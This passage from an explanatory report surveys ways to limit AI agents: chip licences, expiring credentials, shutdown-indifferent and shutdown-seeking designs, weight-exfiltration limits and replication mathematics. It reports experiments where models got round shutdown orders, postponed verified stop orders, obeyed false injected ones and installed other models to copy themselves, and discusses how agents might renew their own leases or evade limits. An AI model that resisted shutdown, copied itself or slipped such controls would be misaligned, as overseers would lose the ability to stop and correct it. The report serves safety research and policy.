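The last version leaves the least unused access, but it depends on an answer key that lists which permissions each step justifies. *CreepScope* therefore treats it as an upper bound on what a real system could achieve, not as something a company could install. Outside an experiment, some other program would have to judge when a step or a task had ended. It could not rely on the agent's word, because the agent might keep reporting that the work was unfinished. A cruder rule, such as ending every session after eight hours and making a person start the next one, is easier to enforce.

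### Chips that need a licence to run

A credential or a task session controls what an agent may reach. A chip licence would act on the computing power itself.

The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would sit throughout the chip, each controlling a simple operation that the chip cannot do without. They would work as follows:

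1. When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer returns a digitally signed licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

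The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

This allowance falls with use, so an agent can make it last by working slowly. A budget without an end date has the same weakness. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists other quantities that a chip could meter, including energy and elapsed time. Elapsed time would work best for stopping an agent that people have forgotten. Petrie has argued for counting the ticks of the chip's internal clock, because they are harder to tamper with and closely track the amount of computing.

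Expiry can slow a system down instead of stopping it completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. An agent could still run on a chip that normally produces 40 tokens per second, but at only 0.4 tokens per second, about the speed of the 15 linked television boxes in Anthropic's experiment.

The proposals differ on who would issue the licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a national regulator or treaty body that sets quotas and could pause AI development by refusing new licences. Intel On Demand, the nearest product on sale, requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain processor features. It shows that licensing parts of a chip is commercially practical, but not that it would stop someone trying to keep a forbidden agent running.

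American legislators are considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which is about tracking exported chips. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, originally planned a bill that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up (Reuters, *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling*). A House committee advanced the Act on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By mid-November, negotiators were discussing whether to include it in the annual defence bill, with a final text due in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

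The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Foster says that Nvidia, one of its members, privately told him tracking is feasible (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). *Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also finds tracking feasible, though with significant shortcomings. But a chip that reports its location keeps working wherever it is. A licence requirement could come later, because the bill would have officials assess further mechanisms, including ones that slow or disable a chip (Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*).

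### A daily credential and a weekly budget

Suppose a company gives an agent a 24-hour credential, which its user renews each morning, and a weekly computing budget, which the finance department approves each Monday. The agent needs both for every step, and any unspent money lapses at the end of the week. One Monday, just after both renewals, everyone forgets about the agent.

The agent stops within 24 hours if both limits work, or if only the budget fails, meaning that the money keeps coming without approval. If only the credential fails, the agent can run for seven days. If both fail, it runs until somebody notices.

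How often both fail depends on what they have in common. Suppose that each limit fails for one forgotten agent in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

If both limits rely on the same account system, and every failure comes from a fault in that system, the limits always fail together, with a chance of one in a hundred. The table applies these rates to 10,000 forgotten agents and assumes that somebody finds those still running after a year. An agent-day is one agent running for one day, by analogy with the mine-year.

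| Limits | Agents that never stop by themselves | Agent-days in a year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Credential only | 100 | 46,400 |
| Both, with independent failures | 1 | About 11,000 |
| Both, with half of each limit's failures shared | About 50 | About 28,500 |
| Both, with all failures shared | 100 | 46,400 |

In the last case, the weekly budget adds no protection beyond what the company's other limit already provides. The M85 had the same problem, because its two fuzes both depended on a single detonator.

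If the account system goes down, nobody can renew either lease and the agent stops, so the design is fail-safe against an outage. A shared fault is dangerous when the system keeps running but wrongly approves renewals. This could happen if an administrator marked the agent's account as permanent or an intruder took over the administrator's login.

The design in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* has this kind of shared dependency, because a single issuer enforces both the time limits and the budget. The limits can restrain an uncooperative agent, but they don't protect against a faulty issuer. Petrie's chip design reduces this kind of dependency by mixing several kinds of security block, so that one flaw would not unlock the whole chip, and by using different keys for different batches of chips.

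A company could do something similar by having its own system issue the credential while an outside computing supplier enforces the budget. Even then, people can make the budget depend on the credential, for example if a finance officer approves money for every agent whose credential is still valid.

The one-in-10,000 figure also applies only to accidental failures. If an agent were working around its limits, the failures would not be random, and after getting past one limit it would presumably try the other.

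### Leases that renew themselves

The easiest way to make a lease useless is to let software renew it. If a program fetches a new credential every hour, a forgotten agent can keep running indefinitely.

Automatic renewal is common partly because short lifetimes also limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential, which is the main reason *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* gives for them. Automatic renewal keeps this protection, since the agent gets a new credential and the stolen copy still expires, but it removes the limit on how long the agent can persist.

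One reply is that the five-plane design turns long-lived authority into a series of renewals, each of which appears in the audit record. This helps if somebody reads the record, but an agent that renews every hour produces 8,760 nearly identical entries a year.

If a person had to renew every lease, a company with 200 agents on daily credentials would need 200 approvals a day. NIST warns that people who get too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds that they start granting broad approvals that the system remembers, which makes renewal automatic again.

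Combining the two looks more workable. Software could renew an hourly credential for up to a week, after which a person would have to decide whether the agent was still needed. A stolen credential would then work for at most an hour, and a forgotten agent would run for at most a week. People would have to make 40 decisions per working day for the 200 agents, or fewer if one person could review all the agents on a project together.

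Who can renew the lease also matters. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes linking each agent's authority cryptographically to the human who granted it. If only that human can renew the lease, an agent whose owner has left the company stops when its lease runs out. The new owner would have to grant the authority again, and so would at least learn that the agent exists.

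### Services that stop when a lease expires

Expiry can also shut off something people need. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues against putting kill switches in the company's processors, which it notes are used in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems. A missed renewal that would be trivial in an office could be serious in a control tower.

This is a good argument against putting licences in every processor, but a weaker one against the actual proposals, which concentrate on the most powerful AI chips. Petrie also plans for interruptions. Licences would last for days, so that operators had time to restore a broken connection, and in an emergency new ones could arrive by satellite or on a hand-carried storage device. The issuer would keep backup copies of its keys in several places, because losing them all would disable every chip permanently.

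A longer licence lets a chip keep working for longer after it loses contact with the issuer, but it also lets an unwanted agent keep running for longer after the issuer decides to stop it. A three-day licence allows up to three more days in either case.

Petrie and colleagues suggest softening the effect of expiry by keeping some uses available without a licence. This baseline might cover small groups of chips, or popular models that the authorities have approved as safe. It would protect hospitals and ordinary businesses from a careless or hostile issuer. It would also let any agent running on an approved model keep running without renewing a licence.

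Choosing who issues the licences raises a similar conflict. If a licence from any one of several governments is enough, no single government can shut down another's chips, but the least careful one can keep any agent running. If all of them must sign, any one of them can block everyone's computing. Petrie and colleagues mention both arrangements, as well as a majority vote, which falls between them.

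For agents in ordinary offices, the more common problem is a lease that ends halfway through a job. Giving each permission its own lease would help. Under the 60-minute limit on reading records and the 20-minute limit on changing them, an agent that received both permissions at once could still read records for 40 minutes after it lost the ability to change them. It could use that time to report what it had left unfinished.

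### Agents that find their own supply

An agent that can obtain its own money, credentials or computing power no longer depends on its owner to renew its lease. Models have already obtained computing power in tests, though Claude Mythos 5 failed to get money.

Some of the replies make the supply harder to steal. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) criticises current credentials for being too broad and easy to copy. It proposes keeping an agent's keys in hardware, so the agent can use them but not take them elsewhere, and having a human sign a mandate that sets out what the agent may do. Cleaning up orphaned credentials would also make theft harder.

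*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes identity binding, which links an agent to an existing legal identity without necessarily making that identity public. A computing supplier could then refuse any agent that had no person or company behind it. This would keep an agent with money but no sponsor from buying computing power, but it would not stop one that used a stolen identity or found a single supplier willing to skip the check.

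Chip licences go further, because an agent with the money to rent a licensed chip would still need the issuer to renew the licence. But this works only if chips that need no licence are scarce, and manufacturers are producing them in ever larger numbers. New designs typically take years to reach the market and longer to displace the old ones, so chips that need no licence would remain plentiful well into the 2030s. A copy of the agent running on somebody else's machine may not need any of its first owner's leases.

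## AI agents designed to accept or seek shutdown

A lease stops an agent that does nothing to keep itself running. But unlike a mine, an agent with an unfinished task may have a reason to renew its own lease or persuade someone else to, and this is where the comparison with munitions is weakest. Some researchers have therefore tried to build the limit into the agent's preferences, so that it has no reason to work around external limits.

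### Why a goal can oppose a limiter

The usual argument has four steps:

1. An agent pursues a goal, such as fetching coffee.
2. It can do little for that goal once somebody switches it off.
3. Staying on therefore improves its chances, and the same is true of almost any other goal.
4. An agent that understands this and can influence its own shutdown will tend to avoid it.

Philosophers call the third step instrumental convergence because agents with very different goals would all find the same means useful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". The argument doesn't require the agent to fear shutdown or value its own survival.

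The fourth step needs more support than it usually gets. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A stop order is also evidence that something has gone wrong, so an agent that cares about the outcome may decide that stopping is best.

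Mathematical versions of the argument have a similar gap. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that a result about most possible goals is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave, because training does not pick a goal at random. Thorstad criticises another theorem for assuming that training teaches an agent nothing about situations it has not met. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake, for example, probably won't steal an albino one either.

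These objections are strong against the claim Thorstad attacks, that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe. But a limiter has to prevent more ordinary failures. A company with 200 agents has a problem if one of them treats a stop order as an obstacle to its task, and the argument gives good reason to expect that some will.

### An agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button

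*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. It lets them alter it or switch it off and does not deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the fault. It also makes sure that its makers can still stop any new agents it builds.

Researchers have studied a small part of the problem of getting AI agents to accept shutdown, using the example of an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose the agent earns points for its normal work until somebody presses the button, and then earns a fixed reward for shutting down. If the shutdown reward is too low, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is too high, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

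Their main candidate for a solution builds on an idea from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. The agent's score after a press includes a correction:

correction = points expected if nobody presses − points expected from shutting down

If an agent expects 50 points from its work and 5 from shutting down, it gets a correction of 45 when its shutdown button is pressed, so it expects 50 either way. The correction changes with the agent's prospects, so the agent would not give up even one point of its work to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down after a press because the correction is then fixed and it can get the other 5 points only by shutting down.

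This design makes the agent value having its shutdown button pressed exactly as much as having it left unpressed, which can give it a reason to press the button itself. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score with the button unpressed would rise to 10. The correction that keeps the two outcomes equal would then give the agent 10 points after tails as well.

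The arm doesn't change how the coin lands, but building it raises the agent's expected utility, so the agent builds it. An agent that could not reach its shutdown button might commit itself to causing damage after bad luck so that people would press the button. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the designs they examined met all their requirements.

### No preference between short and long runs

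*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a different kind of indifference. The agent may prefer one run to another of the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

No single score can represent these preferences, but they are familiar from everyday choices. Someone buying ice cream might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

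Thornley derives a rule called Neutrality from this condition and several others. Under Neutrality, the agent never sacrifices anything merely to change the likely time of its shutdown. One of the other conditions also comes from the ice-cream shop example. If a wheel decides your flavour and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel.

Thornley's example is an agent that has gone wrong and cares only about making paperclips. People want to shut it down, and resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip.

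| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a short run | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips in a short run | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of a long run | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips in a long run | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown, because resisting gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing shutdown gives (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in a short run, and 3 instead of 2 in a long one, so it allows shutdown. The only advantage of resisting is that it makes a long run more likely, and the agent ignores that.

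Thornley argues that an agent with no preference about how long it runs would not resist shutdown at random half the time, because real choices hardly ever settle the length of a run. Each option leaves some chance of every length, as in the table, and Neutrality then determines which option the agent chooses.

The result depends on resistance using resources that the agent could otherwise put toward its goal. Thornley expects that it nearly always will, because resisting takes time and computing power. One exception is an agent that happens to block the shutdown button by building its paperclip factory on top of it. Having several ways to shut the agent down makes it unlikely to block them all by accident.

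### What this neutrality costs

An agent that ignores its chances of an early shutdown can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it earns a further $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals. Its owner can expect $100 from honest work and $3 from theft, but the agent steals, because theft brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early.

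Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to care about the law. That is an advantage over an agent that resists shutdown, but it helps only if the damage done before the shutdown is tolerable. A mine with a perfect timer can likewise do intolerable damage in its first two weeks.

Thorstad objects that full neutrality hurts performance. Suppose an agent can press a button that gives it more time to collect coins. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra time would bring. Thorstad compares its reasoning to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money. That argument fails because paying makes jail less likely.

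Thornley, discussing a similar case, answers that such reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers one outcome to the other, as taxpayers prefer to stay out of jail. The agent has no such preference about how long it runs, so it makes no logical error, but its owner still loses the coins. Some of that loss is an unavoidable result of the limit, because an agent that always took more time when it could would be the kind that needs a limiter.

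Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have tried training agents this way. They lowered an agent's reward when it repeatedly chose runs of the same length, which pushes it to vary its choice. In *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (2026), they then gave two small language models written choices in which the model could give something up to make a later shutdown more likely.

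| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying, before training | 62% | 42% |
| Average probability of paying, after training | 30% | 23% |
| Questions where paying was the likeliest answer, before | 59% | 53% |
| Questions where paying was the likeliest answer, after | 1% | 0% |

The training questions had involved no chance, so the models had carried the lesson over to a new kind of problem. But they still fell short of Neutrality, which requires a zero probability of accepting a loss to influence when shutdown happens. A model that always gave its most likely answer would now almost never accept such a loss, while one that picked answers according to their probabilities, as language models often do, would still accept it in about a quarter of cases. The Llama model also overgeneralized, becoming reluctant to delay shutdown even when delaying was better for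 runs of every length.

### An agent whose only goal is shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get work out of it, people would block its access to its off-switch until it has done what they asked.

Obstacles between an agent and its shutdown button also serve as a tripwire. If people worry that an agent might learn to hack, they can lock the button in a safe that only a hacker could open. An agent that can't hack works in return for access to the safe. An agent that learns to hack opens the safe and switches itself off. This design is fail-safe, like an air brake, because the failure people fear, an agent getting past its restraints, leaves the agent off.

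*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes a version of a shutdown-seeking agent that also has a second goal. The agent first tries to get itself shut down, and works on an ordinary task only if that fails.

Both versions depend on training the agent to have the right goal. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an agent trained to press a shutdown button might come to value pressing the button instead of shutting down. It could then disconnect the button and keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a related failure, in which an agent learns to value the steps towards shutdown and stays on so that it can keep taking them.

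The best-known objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that an agent that wants to be shut down has a reason to cause trouble until somebody does it. Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a problem of how to design the obstacles between the agent and shutdown. Their example is an agent that should draw cute animals but draws disturbing pictures to make people switch it off. They suggest responding to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which cuts the agent's computing power until it is almost off and cannot speed up the process. Doing its task would then be the faster way for the agent to get shut down.

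They add that people can learn from each failure and try again with better obstacles. That works if the agent causes trouble with disturbing pictures, but not if its first attempt does permanent harm. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* gives the extreme case of an AI that shuts itself down by blowing up the world. Experimenting with obstacles becomes less safe as the agent becomes able to do more damage.

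They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development, and releasing agents with other goals once that process is well tested. This avoids selling customers an agent that seeks shutdown, but the released agents would have no tripwire.

A shutdown-seeking agent also isn't fully corrigible. It might let people switch it off but resist having its goal changed, since an agent without that goal is less likely to be shut down.

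### Successors without the limit

Any of these agents might build or start another agent that lacks its preferences, just as somebody can copy a worm and leave out its stop date. Soares and colleagues found that indifference does not prevent this. They describe an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. It would not accept even slight inconvenience to make the machines obey a stop command, because the correction makes up for whatever it would lose in a shutdown.

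Thornley argues that the easiest successor for a neutral agent to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral. Removing the neutrality without losing the abilities would probably take a new round of training. Thornley also argues that a neutral agent won't give anything up to hide what it is doing, so people should be able to notice. A comment posted with Cullen and colleagues' results concedes that the design itself gives no guarantee, because a neutral agent would start other agents if doing so looked worthwhile for runs of every length.

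The point about copies is weaker than it looks, because an agent that can install an existing open-weight model, as the Claude and GPT agents did in Palisade Research's tests, doesn't have to train a successor. If a neutral agent did this, nobody would have trained its successor to be neutral.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that a shutdown-seeking agent would have the same worries about a successor that people have about AI. It would want the successor to behave predictably, and might well give it the goal of shutdown too. But the agent needs the successor to behave only until the agent itself is shut down, and has no reason to care what happens afterwards. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* raises the more worrying possibility that the agent might launch other powerful systems to make sure its own shutdown succeeds.

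### Whether current models resist shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models at the time (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown and went on to further problems in 88–95% of trials.

Resistance to shutdown could be self-preservation, or the model could be following instructions, since it was told to finish the problems and not told to let the shutdown happen. To test this, the experimenters added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

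Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then made the instructions even clearer. Thorstad reports that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown entirely once they were told how to shut themselves down. They also stopped when told that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. The second result is hard to reconcile with self-preservation, because a model trying to survive should resist replacement more than an unexplained interruption.

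Ambiguity about which instruction took priority therefore explains most of the behaviour in this experiment, though it involved only one kind of task. The same ambiguity affected the test in which agents replaced copies of a service that somebody kept shutting down. But this explanation doesn't refute the argument about coffee, which doesn't depend on the agent wishing to survive. A model that ignores a shutdown so it can finish its maths problems is staying on as a means to that end. The cause matters in practice because clearer instructions can fix an ambiguous ranking, but they might not restrain an agent that valued its own survival.

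### Stop orders that an agent can check

A much larger study in October 2026 found that models usually stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a stop order into recordings of agents doing software work and asked a model to respond. They ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the order came from its real operator.

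Models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of tests on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4% of tests on recorded sessions with real developers. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the highest rate. The last column comes from a separate test without signatures, in which the researchers hid a false stop order in a file or search result the agent was reading.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Obeyed a false order |
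|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When shutdown orders are unsigned, a model that readily obeys its operator tends to obey impostors too. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted nearly all genuine orders but also most of the false ones, while Fable 5 rejected almost all the false orders and nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. Some apparent resistance to shutdown is therefore sensible caution. When it could check a signature, Fable 5 stopped every time on this benchmark.

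The reasons models gave only partly fit this picture. In 39% of the noncompliant responses on Terminal-Bench 2, the model called the order suspicious, and in 22% it put the task first. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had verified the signature. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed that an order was real, then postponed the shutdown because it had not submitted its finished work. In other failures, which were closer to clerical errors, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone.

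Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason may not be the real one, and on one benchmark about half of the failures had no stated reason. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models, acting as judges, easily identified the benchmark recordings as tests, but rated the developer sessions and real use about equally likely to be tests. The low failure rate in the developer sessions is therefore the more reassuring result.

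These tests measured only how a model behaves after it receives a stop order. An agent that talked its operator out of sending the order would get a perfect score. The tests also covered only goals given as part of the task, so they cannot show how a model would respond to a stop order if training had given it a harmful goal of its own.

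## Limits on where an AI agent can go and how often it can be copied

An AI agent can obey a stop order only if it receives one, and nobody can send an order to a copy they don't know about. The non-contagious biological agents in the American stockpile suggest another kind of limit. By analogy, a non-contagious AI agent might damage the systems it can reach, but it could not set up a working copy of itself anywhere else.

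Many commercial agents are already partly limited in this way, because their model's weights stay on the developer's computers. That can keep the developer's own model from spreading, but its agents can still spread a different model, whereas anthrax cannot start an outbreak of another disease. In Palisade Research's tests, Claude and GPT agents with no access to their own weights installed somebody else's open-weight model.

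### Weights that the agent cannot read

A model does not need to read its own weights file to work. Processors load the file, and the agent's tools only exchange text with the model, so for most tasks a developer can deny an agent access to the file without making the agent less useful. The exception is an agent that does AI research for its developer, because training and studying models means working with weights.

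*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to handle that exception. The draft, from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies, aims to make it possible to protect against the most capable governments by 2028 or 2029. The developer's research network would have no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights would sit in smaller "weight enclaves", which would run only tested and digitally signed code. AI models would run experiments outside the enclaves.

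The draft is mainly about foreign spies. It treats a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems as an insider threat and says the defences against both will likely overlap, but it leaves measures specific to such models to later versions. The overlap is probably incomplete, because an agent already works inside the systems a spy would first have to get into.

Some protections of this kind are in use. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two parties must authorise access to model weights. The rule is fail-safe if one party is away, because nobody gets in, but it does not help if both approve without checking.

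### Weights that run only on approved chips

A stolen weights file would be useless if only certain chips could decrypt it. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues propose, the weights would reach the chip encrypted, and the chip would decrypt them internally and encrypt them again before anything left. This comes close to a passive limiter, because a copy on any other machine lacks the key whether or not anyone notices the theft. The encryption would restrict which chips can run a particular model, whereas a chip licence limits how long a chip can keep running.

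Parts of the design already exist in commercial AI chips, which offer some protected computing. But memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and manufacturers don't claim that commercial designs withstand physical attack. Current chips also cannot stop someone from combining several permitted operations to get data out. The full version remains a proposal because new security features take years to develop.

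### Limits on outgoing data

A model's weights are much larger than the text it produces, so a limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights while leaving room for ordinary use. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than that, whatever the method. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the data centre lets out 10 gigabytes a day, sending them all out would take at least 100 days. The same daily allowance would carry about 2.5 billion tokens of ordinary text.

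A daily limit on data transfers only delays the theft of a model's weights, so somebody still has to notice it. Anthropic has "preliminary" controls that can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual use of bandwidth. The company expects the limits to become low enough over time that stealing weights before anyone notices would be very difficult. The SL5 draft proposes a physical limit on the connection, which would hold even if other defences failed. Larger transfers would have to be made on encrypted storage devices, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

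Strict limits also inconvenience customers, who need to receive the model's answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers, because text generally compresses much better than weights. In the strictest version of this proposal, the most capable model would answer only short questions from a weaker "gateway" model, which would then write the full reply.

This method protects large models best. At 10 gigabytes a day, the 9-billion-parameter model that fits into 4.5 gigabytes could leave in about 11 hours. Small models are also the ones that could run on household devices.

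### Permission for each new copy

A separate authority could also decide whether an agent may copy itself at all. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider AI systems that undergo Darwinian evolution. In their breeder scenario, humans choose which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In their ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment and nobody chooses which ones do. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the three researchers want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete".

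That is a proposal, and no country appears to have such an authority. Some harnesses already implement a much narrower version by requiring approval before an agent starts another agent. The more copies each agent tries to make, the stricter the approver has to be.

### A failure rate when copies multiply

If 10,000 mines each have a 1% chance of outlasting their timers, about 100 of them will, and that number won't grow. If AI agents can be copied, a single agent that fails to shut down could become many.

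Suppose that an agent has lost the limit that keeps it from copying itself, and that it makes *m* copies. Each copy starts with a new limit, which fails independently with probability *p*. Only the copies whose limits fail can make copies of their own:

average number of unrestricted successors = *m* × *p*

This number works like *R* for a contagious disease, so the group dies out below 1 and can keep growing above it. The table starts from one unrestricted agent and applies the same 1% failure rate to two different numbers of copies.

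| | *m* = 50 | *m* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted successors per agent | 0.5 | 2 |
| Expected number after 5 rounds | 0.03 | 32 |
| Expected number after 10 rounds | 0.001 | 1,024 |
| Chance that the group dies out | 100% | About 20% |

At a 1% failure rate, if each unrestricted agent makes 50 copies, there will be about two unrestricted agents in total on average, including the first. If each makes 200, the group usually keeps growing, though it dies out by chance about one time in five. Containing agents that make 200 copies each requires a failure rate below 0.5%, and at 2,000 copies each the rate must be below 0.05%. A fixed standard like the 1% for submunitions would therefore be of little use here unless something also limited the number of copies.

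Takashita's *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) applies the same mathematics to approvals. If each agent asks to start eight others, the population can grow once the approver accepts more than one request in eight. In simulations just below that threshold, with an average of 0.9 successors per agent, no population reached 100,000. Just above it, with 1.1 successors, 21% did, even though the approver refused about 86% of requests, a rate that would probably feel strict to a person reviewing them.

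A cap on the total number of agents ever started limits the population at any approval rate. In Takashita's simulations, a cap of 4,096 kept every population below 100,000, as it must, because a population can't exceed the number of agents ever started. The hard part is building a counter that no copy can avoid. The limit in the Xerox worms counted only working segments, so it missed the copies that crashed.

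### Failures that copies inherit

The calculation above assumes that whether a copy has a working limit doesn't depend on whether its parent had one. That is reasonable if the limit is imposed from outside, like a cap on outgoing data, but wrong if the limit is part of what the agent copies. In that case, an agent that lacks the limit makes copies that also lack it, so *p* rises from 1% to 100% for its descendants.

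Suppose a company releases a million agents and only one limiter fails. If that agent and all its descendants each make one copy per day, their number doubles daily and reaches 1,048,576 after 20 days, more than the number of agents that still have the limit. If one limiter in a thousand failed instead, the initial 1,000 unrestricted agents would pass a million after ten days, so making the limiter a thousand times more reliable delays that point by ten days.

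Later variants of WannaCry spread after somebody altered the check that had stopped the original. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, imperfect control over reproduction selects for whatever escapes it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

How soon this could happen with AI is disputed. In a commentary on *Evolvable AI*, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called the assessment of how close it is "overstated". Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that selection need not make AI selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answered that models have already copied themselves in tests, and that regulators should not wait for certainty when the possible harms include societal collapse.

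Boudry has the stronger argument about evolution today. The tests used machines that researchers had prepared, and showed that agents could copy themselves, but not that a population was changing through selection. But the doubling in the example requires no further evolution once one limiter is lost, so a developer should worry about inherited failures well before anything like a new species appears.

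Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need something measurable before they can control replication. The product *m* × *p* is one candidate, but a very small *p* is hard to measure, as the Pentagon's mine tests showed, and testers would also have to know whether copies inherit the failure.

### Agents that help one another

The assumption that agents act independently may also fail. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of agents that grows when they break into computers and start new agents faster than owners and defenders shut them down. If the agents work separately, their success depends only on each one's ability. If they share discoveries and divide the work, a larger group succeeds more often, so the same agents can die out in a small group and multiply in a large one.

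As a made-up example, suppose a population loses 20% of its agents each period, and a successful joint attempt adds one new agent for every existing one. The population stays the same size on average if 20% of attempts succeed. If ten agents succeed 10% of the time, their number shrinks by an average of 10% per period, while a population of 1,000 that succeeds 30% of the time grows by an average of 10%.

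A test of ten agents would then make 1,000 seem safer than they are. Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose increasing the number gradually in controlled environments and measuring how hacking ability grows with it. They describe their model as a toy that makes no precise predictions. It also assumes that a large group loses the same share of its members as a small one. This is doubtful because defenders should find 1,000 cooperating agents more easily than ten. If the share lost rose quickly enough with group size, the population might never start growing rapidly.

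### Registers and identifiers

The unrecorded minefields of 1991 show why it helps to know where a hazard is. Most of the details that Amended Protocol II now requires armies to record have a plausible equivalent for agents:

| Record for a minefield | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Estimated location | Machines and accounts it may use |
| Number of mines | Number of copies running |
| Type | Model and version |
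| Time of laying | Time it started |
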